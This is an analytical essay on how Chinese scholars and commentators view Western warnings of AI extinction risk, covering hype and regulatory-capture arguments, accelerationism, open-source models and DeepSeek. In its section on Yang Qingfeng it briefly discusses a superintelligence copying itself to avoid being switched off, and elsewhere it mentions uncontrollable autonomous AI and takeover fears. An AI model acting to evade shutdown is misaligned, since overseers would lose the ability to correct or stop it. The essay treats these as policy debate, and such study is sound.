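Dong starts by asking why, if AI truly threatens human existence, even survival can't unite humanity. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe nodded gravely. Meetings like this produce calls for cooperation and signed declarations, but everyone then goes back to competing.

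Her answer begins with how governments usually handle a dangerous technology, which is to identify the risk and then design rules for it. That works for nuclear weapons, whose blast and fallout anyone can measure, and climate change has measurable indicators too. But nobody can settle by measurement whether AI's greatest danger is mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination, a takeover by superintelligent machines or something still unknown. Each party can therefore start with the rules that suit it, work back to a danger that would justify them, and try to get its own definition of the risk treated as "scientific consensus".

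According to Dong, the United States stresses "existential risks" from "frontier models", the most advanced systems, which draws attention to Silicon Valley. American companies then appear to be both the source of the danger and partners that every government needs to control it. Europe emphasizes ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can extend its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good". Although she was writing in a state newspaper, Dong describes this as a narrative too, one that "challenges Western dominance while calling for multipolar governance".

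Companies do the same on a smaller scale. OpenAI emphasises alignment, the work of making AI pursue human goals, which is both a real technical problem and one of the company's strengths. Anthropic promotes and claims special expertise in "constitutional AI", a method of training a model to follow written principles. Dong adds that computer scientists, philosophers and economists each warn of the danger that highlights the value of their own profession.

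With that addition, Dong differs somewhat from the Western critics. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender contrast "glorified press releases about existential risks" with science that investigates real harms. Dong treats neither side as neutral, since in her account a researcher who warns of discrimination is also promoting a discipline. She agrees with the critics that companies gain from extinction talk, but she never says that it distracts from present harms. Her article mentions discrimination and unemployment only as rival candidates for the greatest risk.

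Dong mentions only Hinton and names no Western critic. Her article is therefore a parallel argument, and it covers only one of the four claims, the one about who gains. She doesn't accuse Washington of using safety talk to hold China back, so the article doesn't fit the containment reading either. It is better evidence of what a Tsinghua researcher will tell foreigners than of what Chinese academics tell one another, because she wrote it in English and Tsinghua's centre reposted the English text with a short Chinese summary.

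She does not deny the danger. "Acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality," she writes, and she wants technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards however people define the risk. She wants the public to develop "risk immunity", the habit of asking whose interests a warning serves without panicking at doomsday prophecies or falling for utopias. She also considers cooperation indispensable, but instead of one global agreement she proposes "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different rules, learn from one another and keep one another in check.

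Her comparison with nuclear weapons weakens her own explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads even though nobody disputed the blast or the fallout. Countries can fail to restrain themselves over a danger they all accept, because each fears being the only one to hold back. The failure of AI warnings to produce cooperation is therefore weak evidence that interested parties shaped those warnings.

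### What a motive proves

Dong avoids a common mistake in arguments about hype, the genetic fallacy of rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. A company can profit from a true warning, as smoke alarm makers do when people worry about fire.

A motive does matter when listeners have little to go on except the speaker's word. How much it matters depends on what the speaker would have said if there were no danger. Suppose a reader puts the chance that advanced AI threatens human survival at 10 percent, and then hears AI companies warn of it. Bayes' rule gives the reader's new estimate:

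P(real | warning) = P(warning | real) × P(real) ÷ P(warning)

The percentages in this table are invented to show how the rule works:

| How the companies behave | Chance they warn if the danger is real | Chance they warn if it isn't | Reader's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They warn mostly when there is danger | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| They warn either way, because it pays | 90% | 90% | 10% |
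| They hide real dangers and advertise imaginary ones | 30% | 90% | About 4% |

In the first row, a warning about a real danger has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and a false alarm has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. So 25 percent of warnings (0.09 out of 0.36) are about real dangers.

The claim that companies gain from extinction talk supports the second row. If they would warn whether or not the danger was real, their warning is not evidence either way, and a sensible reader goes back to 10 percent but has no reason to go lower. Someone who concludes from the profits alone that the danger is imaginary is wrongly treating the warning as evidence against it.

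Getting below 10 percent requires something like the third row, in which companies keep quiet about the dangers they believe in. A sceptic could build on Kayser-Bril's contrast with the cigarette companies and argue that a firm that really thought its product was lethal would hide it. This argument has some force for firms that expect a warning to reduce their sales, but much less for firms whose employees may resign and publish what they know, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026.

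Warnings from people with no stake in the companies are a better guide, and some are Chinese. Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi and colleagues (2021), in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical countermeasures for security risks of artificial general intelligence"), wrote that humanity might face major security risks once AGI arrives. Their co-authors include Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two of China's best-known computer scientists. The researchers traced the danger to models that nobody can explain, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to an autonomous consciousness that people can't control. They proposed assessing a system's abilities, motives and behaviour, strictly limiting its basic values, and giving it human values.

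Liu and colleagues published more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and Silicon Valley's valuations can't explain why they did. They had interests of their own, and Dong would notice that they also recommended training more researchers in strong AI. Experts can also agree and be wrong. But their paper makes it hard to argue that such warnings exist only because American companies profit from them.

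The same reasoning applies to reassurances about extinction risk. A company that wants to release a model quickly, or a government that wants growth, benefits if the public thinks the danger is imaginary. A reader who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should discount a developer's reassurances for the same reason, whether the developer is American or Chinese.

### Critics of acceleration

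Several other Chinese scholars who examine Silicon Valley's ideas accuse it of moving too fast. They criticize accelerationism, the doctrine that people should speed up technological change even if existing institutions break. They say that companies ignore the danger of AI, while critics of the doom narrative say nearly the opposite, that companies exaggerate it. The two groups are easy to confuse because they dislike the same executives, but the critics of accelerationism often rely on the danger being real.

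Chen Yun, a political scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes the complaint about speed in *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital governance in the AI era"), published in the Chinese journal Science and Technology Review in 2026. Chen uses the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between value rationality, which concerns whether a goal is worth pursuing, and instrumental rationality, which concerns only how to reach it efficiently. A modern society needs both, and Chen fears that with AI the means are again becoming the end, as they did when factories turned workers into appendages of machines.

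Chen sees a conflict between two philosophies in Silicon Valley. Effective accelerationists regard evolution and rising entropy as laws of the universe, so they want AI to advance at full speed and oppose any government regulation. If AI eventually replaces humans, they consider that an upgrade of life. Chen calls this social Darwinism extended across species. The opposing camp, which Chen labels "superalignmentism" (超级对齐主义) and considers humanist, follows Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems. It wants researchers to make sure that AI's goals match human values before AI becomes truly powerful, even if that slows development.

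Chen counts the people most worried that a superintelligence might destroy humanity as humanists, whereas Hanna and Bender regard them as part of the industry's hype. Chen also disagrees with Dong, who treats OpenAI's talk of alignment as partly self-promotion. Chen interprets the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 as a contest between the two philosophies, in which the board stood for value rationality and lost. That interpretation is probably too simple. Chen relies on a Reuters report that a model called Q* set off the crisis, and concedes in a footnote that outside discussion of Q* is mostly guesswork.

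Chen defends doom warnings outright, concluding that a dismissive attitude to the doom narrative is frightening, but the narrative itself is not (末日论并不可怕，可怕的是不以为然的态度). Chen's precedent is *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report in which the Club of Rome, an international think tank, warned that exponential growth would bring collapse in the first half of the twenty-first century. Chen says the collapse never came because people heard the warning and changed how they produced and lived.

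The precedent is of limited help. The first half of the century has more than twenty years left, so it's too early to say that the collapse was avoided, let alone why. And if the absence of a disaster counts as proof that the warning worked, no warning can ever be proved wrong, which is what critics of extinction talk object to.

Yet Chen says far more about present harms than the press reports do, and some of the examples are Chinese. Since 2024, e-commerce platforms in China have widely adopted AI for customer service and laid off large numbers of the workers who used to provide it. Chen remarks that consumers seldom realise their convenience may mean someone else has lost a job. Elderly people struggle with services that exist only online, and foreigners without a Chinese phone number or bank card can't use Chinese apps at all. Chen also lists biased hiring and credit scoring, leaks of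 private data, the energy that large models consume, and the difficulty of assigning blame when a self-driving car crashes or a medical system misdiagnoses a patient.

Chen also discusses exploited labour, but draws on a different Western literature. The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis argues that "technofeudalism" has replaced capitalism. He says platforms such as Amazon own the marketplace, as lords once owned land, and take a share of what others sell there, sometimes 30 percent or more, as "cloud rent". Algorithms direct the movements of couriers and warehouse workers, whom he calls a "cloud proletariat", and people who post on social media work for the platform unpaid. Chen combines this with the French economist Cédric Durand's account of Uber drivers, who can leave one platform only for another much like it.

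Chen shares many of the critical-AI researchers' concerns but rejects their central complaint. In Chen's view, the rule of the platforms and the possible eclipse of humanity both follow from letting technology advance without asking what it is for. Chen does not suggest in the essay that worrying about one leaves less concern for the other, and treats the pause letter simply as an example of scientists and citizens asking for regulation.

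### Accelerationism in Washington

In *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"), Ji Weidong (2026), a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, traces the idea from philosophy seminars to the White House. The essay grew out of an October 2025 forum at the University of Hong Kong and appeared in June 2026 in Twenty-First Century, a Hong Kong journal. It therefore shows what a leading mainland academic thinks, but not what a mainland journal would print.

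Ji begins with the British philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s wanted to push capitalism and technology until the existing order dissolved. In 2012 Land formed an intellectual alliance with Curtis Yarvin, an American software engineer and blogger supported by the investor Peter Thiel. They proposed running the state like a company, with a chief executive in charge and decisions based on market signals and algorithms rather than public opinion. They admired Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai. Land moved to Shanghai, and Ji thinks that in its skyscrapers and AI conferences he found the future he had been looking for.

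Effective accelerationism came later, after the release of ChatGPT. Its programme was the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Ji sees its influence, "more or less" (或多或少), in three American measures: a bill the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and its legislative framework of March 2026. He ends by asking whether the alliance of technology executives with state power is a "Washington Consensus 2.0". The original Washington Consensus was a set of free-market reforms that Washington-based institutions urged on developing countries.

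The essay is weakest where it links philosophy to policy. Companies had plain commercial reasons to want a ban on state rules, and the Senate removed the ban from the bill. Ji's list of the men who have merged with state power includes Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all of whom signed the extinction statement in 2023. Western critics accuse these executives of spreading fear about AI, while Ji accuses them, or at least their circle, of fearing it too little.

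Ji also treats an AI company's warning of danger as credible. He writes in a note that Claude Mythos was good enough at finding software flaws to threaten banks and hospitals, and that this alarmed American agencies and led them to intervene. In his account, the warning produced at least some of the government attention that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute thinks such warnings prevent.

Analysts at the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, a research institute under the Ministry of Science and Technology, make a more political case. China Policy's *'accelerationism'*, an English digest of their article, lists four objections to accelerationists: they play up technology's benefits and ignore its costs, replace criticism of capitalist relations of production with a focus on technology, leave control to a small elite, and believe that technology determines history, which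 can make them utopian.

The analysts also blame accelerationists for American technology blockades. They describe an elite that thinks the United States and its allies can achieve every future breakthrough behind "high walls", without the rest of the world. This account nearly reverses the containment reading, because it attributes the pressure on China to people who want faster AI development. These people oppose the extinction talk that AI Now connected with export controls.

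China Policy suggests that the article also indirectly criticizes Beijing, which presents technological supremacy as a patriotic duty. This is one firm's interpretation, but it fits the analysts' recommendation that Chinese innovation follow a humanistic logic rather than the logic of capital. A search did not find the Chinese original, so it remains unknown whom the analysts cite.

These essays cast doubt on Dong's claim, made in September 2025, that the United States emphasises existential risk. Two months earlier, the White House had published the plan that Ji counts as accelerationist. Dong's description fits the American companies and the mood of 2023 better than it fits the American government when she wrote.

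### A break on the way to superintelligence

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan, disputes the usual picture of how AI develops, but he doesn't conclude, as someone dismissing extinction warnings might, that today's AI won't lead to anything capable of causing extinction. His 2025 paper, *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the continuity theory of AI and an ontological inquiry"), appeared in Social Sciences in China (中国社会科学), one of the country's most prestigious journals.

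Yang criticizes what he calls the continuity theory. Its supporters think that narrow AI grows into general AI and then into superintelligence, as machines imitate, then match and finally surpass people. They picture this development as a ladder that runs from the programmable computer to models tuned to follow instructions. Yang compares the real course of development to a cracked rock that hasn't yet split.

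He identifies three breaks:

- The technical break comes when AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent. Yang's example is a Google DeepMind robot that can work out which object would serve as a makeshift hammer.
- The philosophical break comes when a machine becomes a knower in its own right. By learning from the physical world, and perhaps from other species, it could acquire knowledge that no human body could have.
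- The ontological break concerns what kinds of being exist. Yang borrows the phrase "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级) from the philosopher Zhao Tingyang for the changes AI brings to human life, and argues that superintelligence would bring a "leap of existence" (存在的飞跃).

The robot is weaker evidence than Yang takes it to be. Picking up a makeshift hammer shows that a system can generalise beyond its training, but not that it is a subject. His claim that a large model's language results from prediction, not meaning, is stronger. Bender would agree with it, and would conclude that fears of a machine takeover are fantasy.

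Yang concludes that people have even more reason to think about superintelligence, because laws and ethics written for tools won't fit it. He grants that much of what people believe about it is imagination. Science fiction supplied the original picture, overexcited technologists added to it, and the media play up conflict between humans and machines to attract attention. In his account, only the media gain from the alarm, and their gain doesn't settle whether superintelligence deserves study. He argues that people should treat it as a real object of study, unlike imaginary things such as a golden mountain or the Monkey King.

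Yang doesn't claim to prove that superintelligence is possible. He wants philosophers to take seriously a future that seems remote or even fictional, partly to overcome short-sightedness about AI. He comes close to complaining that the present distracts people from the distant future, which is the reverse of the Western criticism.

Yang's remedies are stranger than his diagnosis. He proposes a contract between humans and intelligent machines, and suggests that people may have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. Trust alone is unlikely to satisfy anyone who fears that such a machine might copy itself to avoid being switched off, a possibility Yang himself discusses.

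His other work is on the same subject. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) weighs technical responses, including superalignment and Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI". In July 2026 he led a Fudan report, Yang and colleagues (2026), *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), for that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Its advisers included two of China's best-known philosophers of technology, Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Liu Yongmou of Renmin University. They may not agree with the report, but they evidently thought the topic worth their attention.

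### Promises that serve the rich

*超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* ("Transhumans, posthumans and the possible alienation of humanity"), published by Hu Yong in Twenty-First Century in June 2023, is the Chinese essay closest in structure to the distraction argument. Hu, a professor of journalism at Peking University, writes mostly about two migrations that billionaires were then promoting, one to outer space and the other to the metaverse, a shared virtual world.

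Elon Musk used an existential risk argument to justify settling Mars, describing it as insurance against the end of human consciousness. Hu contrasts the project with the needs it neglects. The head of the World Food Programme estimated that 6 billion dollars, about 2 percent of Musk's fortune at the time, would save 41 million people from starving in 2021. The metaverse was also useful to Mark Zuckerberg. The American government was trying to break up his company, and observers noted that a technology that seems new enough can stay ahead of regulators for several years.

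Hu concludes that if humanity loses its standing, it will be because rich elites have disguised their commercial interests as technological progress. As in the Western argument, talk of a grand future obscures a present harm and a company gains. But Hu is attacking promises of escape, not warnings of extinction. He counts misaligned AI and engineered pathogens among the real threats to survival, and thinks a worldwide conversation about extreme risks might be better value than a rush to Mars. He would therefore give extinction more attention than it gets now, while paying less to billionaires' plans for avoiding it.

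Hu is also less severe than that conclusion suggests, and he concedes more to Musk than most of the Western critics would. He accepts that making humanity a multiplanetary species may be good in the long run, and that history may depend on unreasonable people to bring it about.

Liu Yongmou (2024), in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of artificial general intelligence"), distinguishes hype from warning more explicitly. He describes three ways of talking about AGI. Technical experts have no agreed definition or measure of it. Promoters exaggerate it, which has helped the industry grow but has also caused problems. Scholars in the humanities use predictions about it as a critical method, to think through technical and social risks. Liu thus attributes exaggeration to the promoters and treats imagining what could go wrong as part of the remedy. Bender and Gebru don't separate hype and warning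 so neatly, because they think a frightening prediction can sell a product as well as a rosy one.

### Whom the scholars read

None of these scholars cites Gebru, Bender, Torres or Crawford in the available references. Chen's thirteen references include Weber, Kant, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ji's twenty-three notes include references to Land, Yarvin, Andreessen and Benjamin Noys, the British critic who made "accelerationism" an academic term. His closest source to the Western ethics literature is a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Hu relies on Hannah Arendt. Dong's newspaper article has no references. The online reprint of Yang's essay omits his notes, but the many thinkers he discusses in the text do not include Gebru, Bender, Torres or Crawford.

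Two Chinese-language searches for scholars who cite Gebru, Bender, Torres or the acronym TESCREAL also found none. The searches did not cover Crawford, whose book on the resources AI uses seems the most likely of the critics' works to interest a Chinese social scientist. Chinese journal and dissertation databases would be the next place to look.

Ji doesn't use the acronym, although he discusses transhumanism, posthumanism and the singularity and ties them to the people who run Silicon Valley. He traces these ideas to French philosophy and the American far right, whereas Gebru and Torres trace the ones they discuss to eugenics. His account overlaps with theirs because the subject is the same, but the different origins he identifies suggest that he worked from other sources.

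Readers who looked could find the critics' work in Chinese. In *Understanding ‘longtermism’*, an essay for the American magazine Salon, Torres (2022) called longtermism a "bizarre and dangerous ideology fueled by eugenics and capitalism". Xu Zhuanxu translated the essay into Chinese, keeping many of the English terms beside the Chinese ones. The translation relays Torres's argument, but it is unclear where it was published, so it doesn't show how many people in China could have seen it.

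Marxism also gave Chinese scholars a reason to distrust technology companies long before this debate. Yuan Wei (2021), in *人工智能* ("Artificial intelligence"), uses Marx's historical materialism to ask whether AI will rule people or serve them. Yuan argues that AI's benefits and risks both come from how people apply it, which the mode of production ultimately decides. This kind of reasoning is familiar to anyone who has studied Marxism at a Chinese university, so the analysts at the science-policy academy don't need Western critics to object that accelerationists ignore capitalist relations of production.

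The doctrine can also lead writers away from the distraction argument. A writer who believes that the mode of production decides whether AI is dangerous can blame capitalism for the dangers of American AI and expect Chinese AI to be better. That writer would have little reason to ask about present harms in China, such as those to delivery riders in Beijing.

### Near and distant risks together

Chinese scholars who discuss both present and future risks from AI tend to put them in one field. Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science and technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposed making that field a recognised specialism in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"). The paper surveyed both the risks AI was already causing and the forms a major future risk from strong AI might take. It came out in August 2020, almost three years before the Western dispute over the pause letter, so it isn't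 a reply to critics in that dispute.

Wang's case rests on failures of governance that affect both present harms and extinction risk: ethical constraints aren't binding, companies fail to regulate themselves, terrorists can obtain the technology, and no research is off limits. A regulator who wants to stop a biased hiring system has to deal with companies' failure to regulate themselves just as much as one who fears a machine beyond control. This is a better argument for addressing the two problems together than saying that both matter, because it identifies work that would help with both.

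Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains the Communist Party's officials, takes up the idea in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance", 2025). The paper discusses how China could prevent an AI "Chernobyl". Weng complains that existing research treats AI as an ordinary social risk and neglects how an accident would affect the future. Weng's proposals include opening up algorithmic black boxes so that investigators can assign responsibility after an accident, and planning for the worst case with safety thresholds and spare capacity. Weng also wants to stop one generation from passing on AI's energy consumption and "ethical debts" to the next.

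Thinking about catastrophe leads Weng to transparent algorithms and lower energy use, goals that would also fit a critical-AI researcher's priorities. Xie (2025), who works at a school of management in Hangzhou, makes a similar connection in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, complaining that the race to build general-purpose AI leads people to overlook both safety and ethics.

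A ministry official who accepts Wang's argument still has to decide how to divide a fixed budget between helping people harmed now and preventing a future Chernobyl. Opening an algorithm to inspection can help both a rejected job applicant and an accident investigator. But the two concerns compete for money when spending serves only one of them, as with paying the applicant's legal costs or researching the motives of a future superintelligence.

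## The open-source capture argument, combined or kept apart

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain and later ran research at the Chinese company Baidu, made two arguments against extinction talk in 2023. In June he answered the extinction statement with the distraction argument. By October he was making the open-source capture argument, that talk of catastrophe helps large companies get rules that disadvantage their rivals.

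Dong Ting's essay and the Science and Technology Daily article both leave out open source. If one person can hold both the distraction argument and the open-source capture argument, Chinese commentators might be expected to combine them, because Chinese companies have a good deal to lose from rules against openness. Many of China's best systems are open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Open source comes up much more in Chinese writing about the company DeepSeek in 2025 and about American calls to slow AI down in 2026.

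### Ng and LeCun in 2023

In June, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He counted bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power among its real risks, and cited Bender's view that doomsaying distracts from the harms AI already does. He also argued that if regulators work on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which no nuclear power has publicly considered, they have less time for rules on privacy, transparency or antitrust, which might cost technology companies money.

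The letter doesn't mention open source. Unlike Bender, Ng also thought AI's overall effect on society was hugely positive, and he promised to talk to people who feared extinction in case he had missed something.

That October he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community. At almost the same time Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were attempting regulatory capture. He told the scientists who had warned of extinction that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. If those people succeeded, he thought, a few companies would control AI, and that would be the real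 catastrophe because people would come to rely on AI for most of what they know.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rules against catastrophe, such as licences and audits for powerful models, cost a developer roughly the same whatever its size.
2. A large company can pay. A start-up may not be able to, and the publisher of an open-weight model can't meet some requirements at any price, because nobody can monitor or recall a model that strangers have downloaded.
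3. Companies that sell access to closed models lose customers to open ones.
4. These companies therefore have a motive to exaggerate catastrophe and ask for rules against it.
5. If they get the rules, a few companies will control AI, which is worse than the danger the rules address.

The claim about costs is the most solid part. A 10-million-dollar audit (an invented figure) would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns 10 billion dollars and 20 percent at one that earns 50 million. The problem of recall is also real. California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 proposal for safety rules on the largest models, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but its drafters had to limit that duty to copies the developer still controlled.

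The claim about motives is weaker. Altman proposed licences for powerful models to the US Senate in May 2023, but OpenAI's leaders wrote the same month that open-source projects below a high capability threshold should be exempt. A freelance journalist reviewed public statements by the heads of the biggest technology companies for the Obsolete Newsletter and found that most play down the risk of extinction. Elon Musk was the only current head to explicitly call AI an existential risk. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's AI safety bill. Anthropic fits the claim better, because Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

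LeCun also worked for a company with a stake in the debate. Meta was giving away its Llama models, so rules against releasing models openly would have hurt it more than most companies.

### Where the two arguments part

| | Distraction argument | Open-source capture argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premise about extinction | Speculative, or a fantasy | Exaggerated, though some versions leave the question open |
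| Effect of risk talk | Attention, money and regulation move away from present harms | Governments write rules that only large companies can meet |
| Villains | AI companies, whether their models are open or closed | Companies that sell closed models |
| Victims | People whom deployed systems misjudge, watch or underpay | Start-ups, open-source developers and their customers |
| Remedy | More accountability for deployed systems | Fewer rules on developing and publishing models |

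Supporters of both arguments say that talk of AI risk helps companies that are already dominant, but they want very different things from government. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups, told a Senate forum that doomsday predictions could lead to "misguided regulations that could stifle innovation" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* made the same complaint about Amodei, accusing him of wanting to put open models in "software jail".

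Researchers at the AI Now Institute regard this sort of talk as part of the problem. They describe a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" that casts AI regulation as hostile to innovation, and say it has already made lawmakers in Washington and Europe more reluctant to regulate. Casado and critical-AI researchers both dislike extinction talk, but he worries that it may produce regulation, while they worry that it may produce the wrong regulation or none.

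### Doubts about "open" AI

Many critical-AI researchers also doubt that open models take power away from large companies. The best-known argument for this view is *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, who published a revised version in *Nature* in November 2024.

They grant that openness has real uses. Outsiders can inspect an open model, reuse it, and build on it. But a model is only one of the things that AI requires, and they go through the others:

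- Companies seldom publish the data that they trained a model on, even when they publish the model.
- Thousands of people label data and rate a model's answers, often for low pay, and publishing the model does nothing for them.
- Most developers work with software frameworks that Meta and Google created. When outsiders build on those frameworks, their work fits easily into those companies' products.
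- Training and running large models takes expensive chips, which Nvidia dominates and a handful of cloud companies rent out.

A university that downloads a free model may therefore still pay Amazon or Microsoft to run it. Widder, Whittaker and West conclude that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power in AI. They add that companies describe partly open models as "open" when seeking exemptions from regulation, for example in Europe's AI Act. So in their account, appeals to openness are a way to shape the rules, as LeCun says appeals to catastrophe are.

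The Nature version came out about two months before the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which showed that an open-weight model could rival the best American ones at far lower prices. This weakens the paper's argument a little, because a hospital that runs a strong free model on its own machines depends less on OpenAI than it would have in 2023, though it still needs the chips.

The doubts have still lasted. Scott (2026), writing for the American news site Truthout, compares two open letters from July 2026. In the first, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations called for wider use of open-weight models. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including venture capital and defence firms. Four days after that letter appeared, employees of the leading AI companies published another, asking for help to pace AI development. Scott thinks the letters point toward the same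 future, though they seem to disagree. In The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* (2025), a contributor argues that openness in AI models is not the same as freedom.

The criticism also applies to DeepSeek, which published R1's weights but not its training data. Truthdig's *Toward a People's AI* points out that the model isn't fully open source, but still expresses hope because R1 raised the question of what an AI made for people rather than corporations might look like.

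### Runaway capital and DeepSeek

Beijing Cultural Review (文化纵横), a mainland magazine of ideas, took up much the same question in a 2025 editorial. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, whose readers chose the editorial by a wide margin in a vote on what to translate. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* includes English extracts and an analysis by Marianne Lu of the research organisation RAND.

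The editors contrast the path of American "monopolistic tech capital", which pursues profit and technological advantage, with DeepSeek's open-source path, which they call human-centred. They call DeepSeek's success a historic event for three reasons. First, it made a breakthrough with modest resources, so progress isn't reserved for whoever has the most capital. Second, its open models are cheap to run locally, which has brought them quickly into schools, hospitals and factories and eased worries about privacy. Third, it has forced large companies to reconsider a strategy built on intellectual property.

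Elsewhere in the editorial, the editors fear that automation will wear away work, ethics and the ties between people, until humanity loses its connection to the real world. They blame the profit motive for online violence, echo chambers, political dysfunction in the West and perhaps a new Luddite revolt of workers against machines. But they expect "collective action under socialism" to protect social institutions and everyday life.

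These are mostly present harms, and the editors, like the Western critics, blame capital for them. But the harms are to society in general, and the extracts include nothing about wrongful arrests or underpaid data labellers.

The editors also accuse right-wing investors such as Peter Thiel of telling a frightening story for their own benefit. They write that these investors "play up the narrative of U.S.-China competition" to seem more important, and have used it to win export controls against China and deregulation at home, with little regard for the rest of humanity.

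This has the same form as the distraction argument, in that a few people profit from a scare while society suffers. But the scare in the extracts is rivalry with China, and neither the extracts nor Lu's summary mentions human extinction. The editors also complain that American companies face too few rules, whereas Ng and LeCun complained that they would face too many. The editorial is therefore closer to the Chinese critics of acceleration, and to AI Now's attack on the idea of an arms race, than to either argument in the table.

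In the last paragraph, the editors write that OpenAI lobbied the American government in March 2025 to promote "democratic AI" and to ban what it called "authoritarian AI" from China. That is broadly right. OpenAI had sent the White House its suggestions for Trump's AI Action Plan, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counts more than thirty mentions of China in them. Every proposal invokes China, and OpenAI used the rivalry to ask for faster building of data centres, more AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data. It also described DeepSeek as state-controlled.

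A ban on Chinese models would have removed a cheap open-weight competitor to OpenAI, so the editors could have made a capture argument. They would have had to change one part of it, because OpenAI was appealing to national security rather than the risk of catastrophe.

Ding thinks the editorial makes "some overly crude comparisons", and has written before about how Chinese thinkers misperceive American technology strategy. His introduction doesn't say which comparisons he means, but the export controls are a likely candidate. Transformer traces the controls of October 2022 to officials in the Biden administration, some of whom had come from research institutes worried about advanced AI. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Nvidia calls such controls misguided. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a longtime associate of Thiel, would rather have Chinese AI run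 on American chips than have China build its own.

The editors seem to have blamed the wrong Americans. They also missed that people who feared AI catastrophe did help shape measures against China, which would have supported their case. Transformer's main funder, once called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the institutes involved, so Transformer had little reason to invent the account, which makes it more credible.

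The comparison also oversimplifies the Chinese side. The editors credit the socialist system for DeepSeek, but a hedge fund financed the company, which trained its models on Nvidia chips.

Other texts published in China that year made a political case for open source without arguing against extinction talk. Xi Heng and Wang Han (2025), in *以开源通用模型奠定数字社会主义的技术基石* ("Open general-purpose models as the technical cornerstone of digital socialism"), call open models a "technological commons" (技术公地) and quote Marx on productive forces that outgrow private property. Xiong Jie and the Brazilian sociologist Sergio Amadeu come closer to Western critics. In *DeepSeek为什么要开源?* ("Why did DeepSeek go open source?"), which the news site Guancha published in a translation by DeepSeek's own model, they cite Winner for the view that technology is never neutral. They write that AI can concentrate power, or it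 can spread knowledge and help make development fairer. Here they draw directly on a Western tradition, though one older than the dispute over extinction.

An essay that Huanqiu carried soon after Trump's 2025 inauguration shows why the capture argument was hard to use then. Like Chen Yun, its author draws on Varoufakis and Durand to describe American technology companies as modern rentiers, and then criticises Washington for treating concern about AI safety as an obstacle to growth. It is awkward to accuse American capital of ignoring safety and also of exaggerating danger.

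### Amodei's call to slow down

That changed in September 2026. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay urging the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that leading companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards, and that governments with different political systems then try to agree. He wanted a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the idea of a slowdown, while Sacks called it regulatory capture.

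Chinese commentators could now accuse American companies of exaggerating danger, and several did within the week.

Jinduan (锦缎), a business commentary account, published the clearest example of the capture argument made on its own. The title of its 15 September article warns that the American giants' slowdown could in effect strangle open-source models (对开源模型构成实质性绞杀). The writer argues, much as Ng might, that only two to five laboratories have the money, lawyers and lobbyists to cope with resident evaluators, release permits and auditable training. On this account, a Chinese laboratory or an American start-up could no longer get ahead through cheaper training and free distribution, because the leaders would have set the terms of competition.

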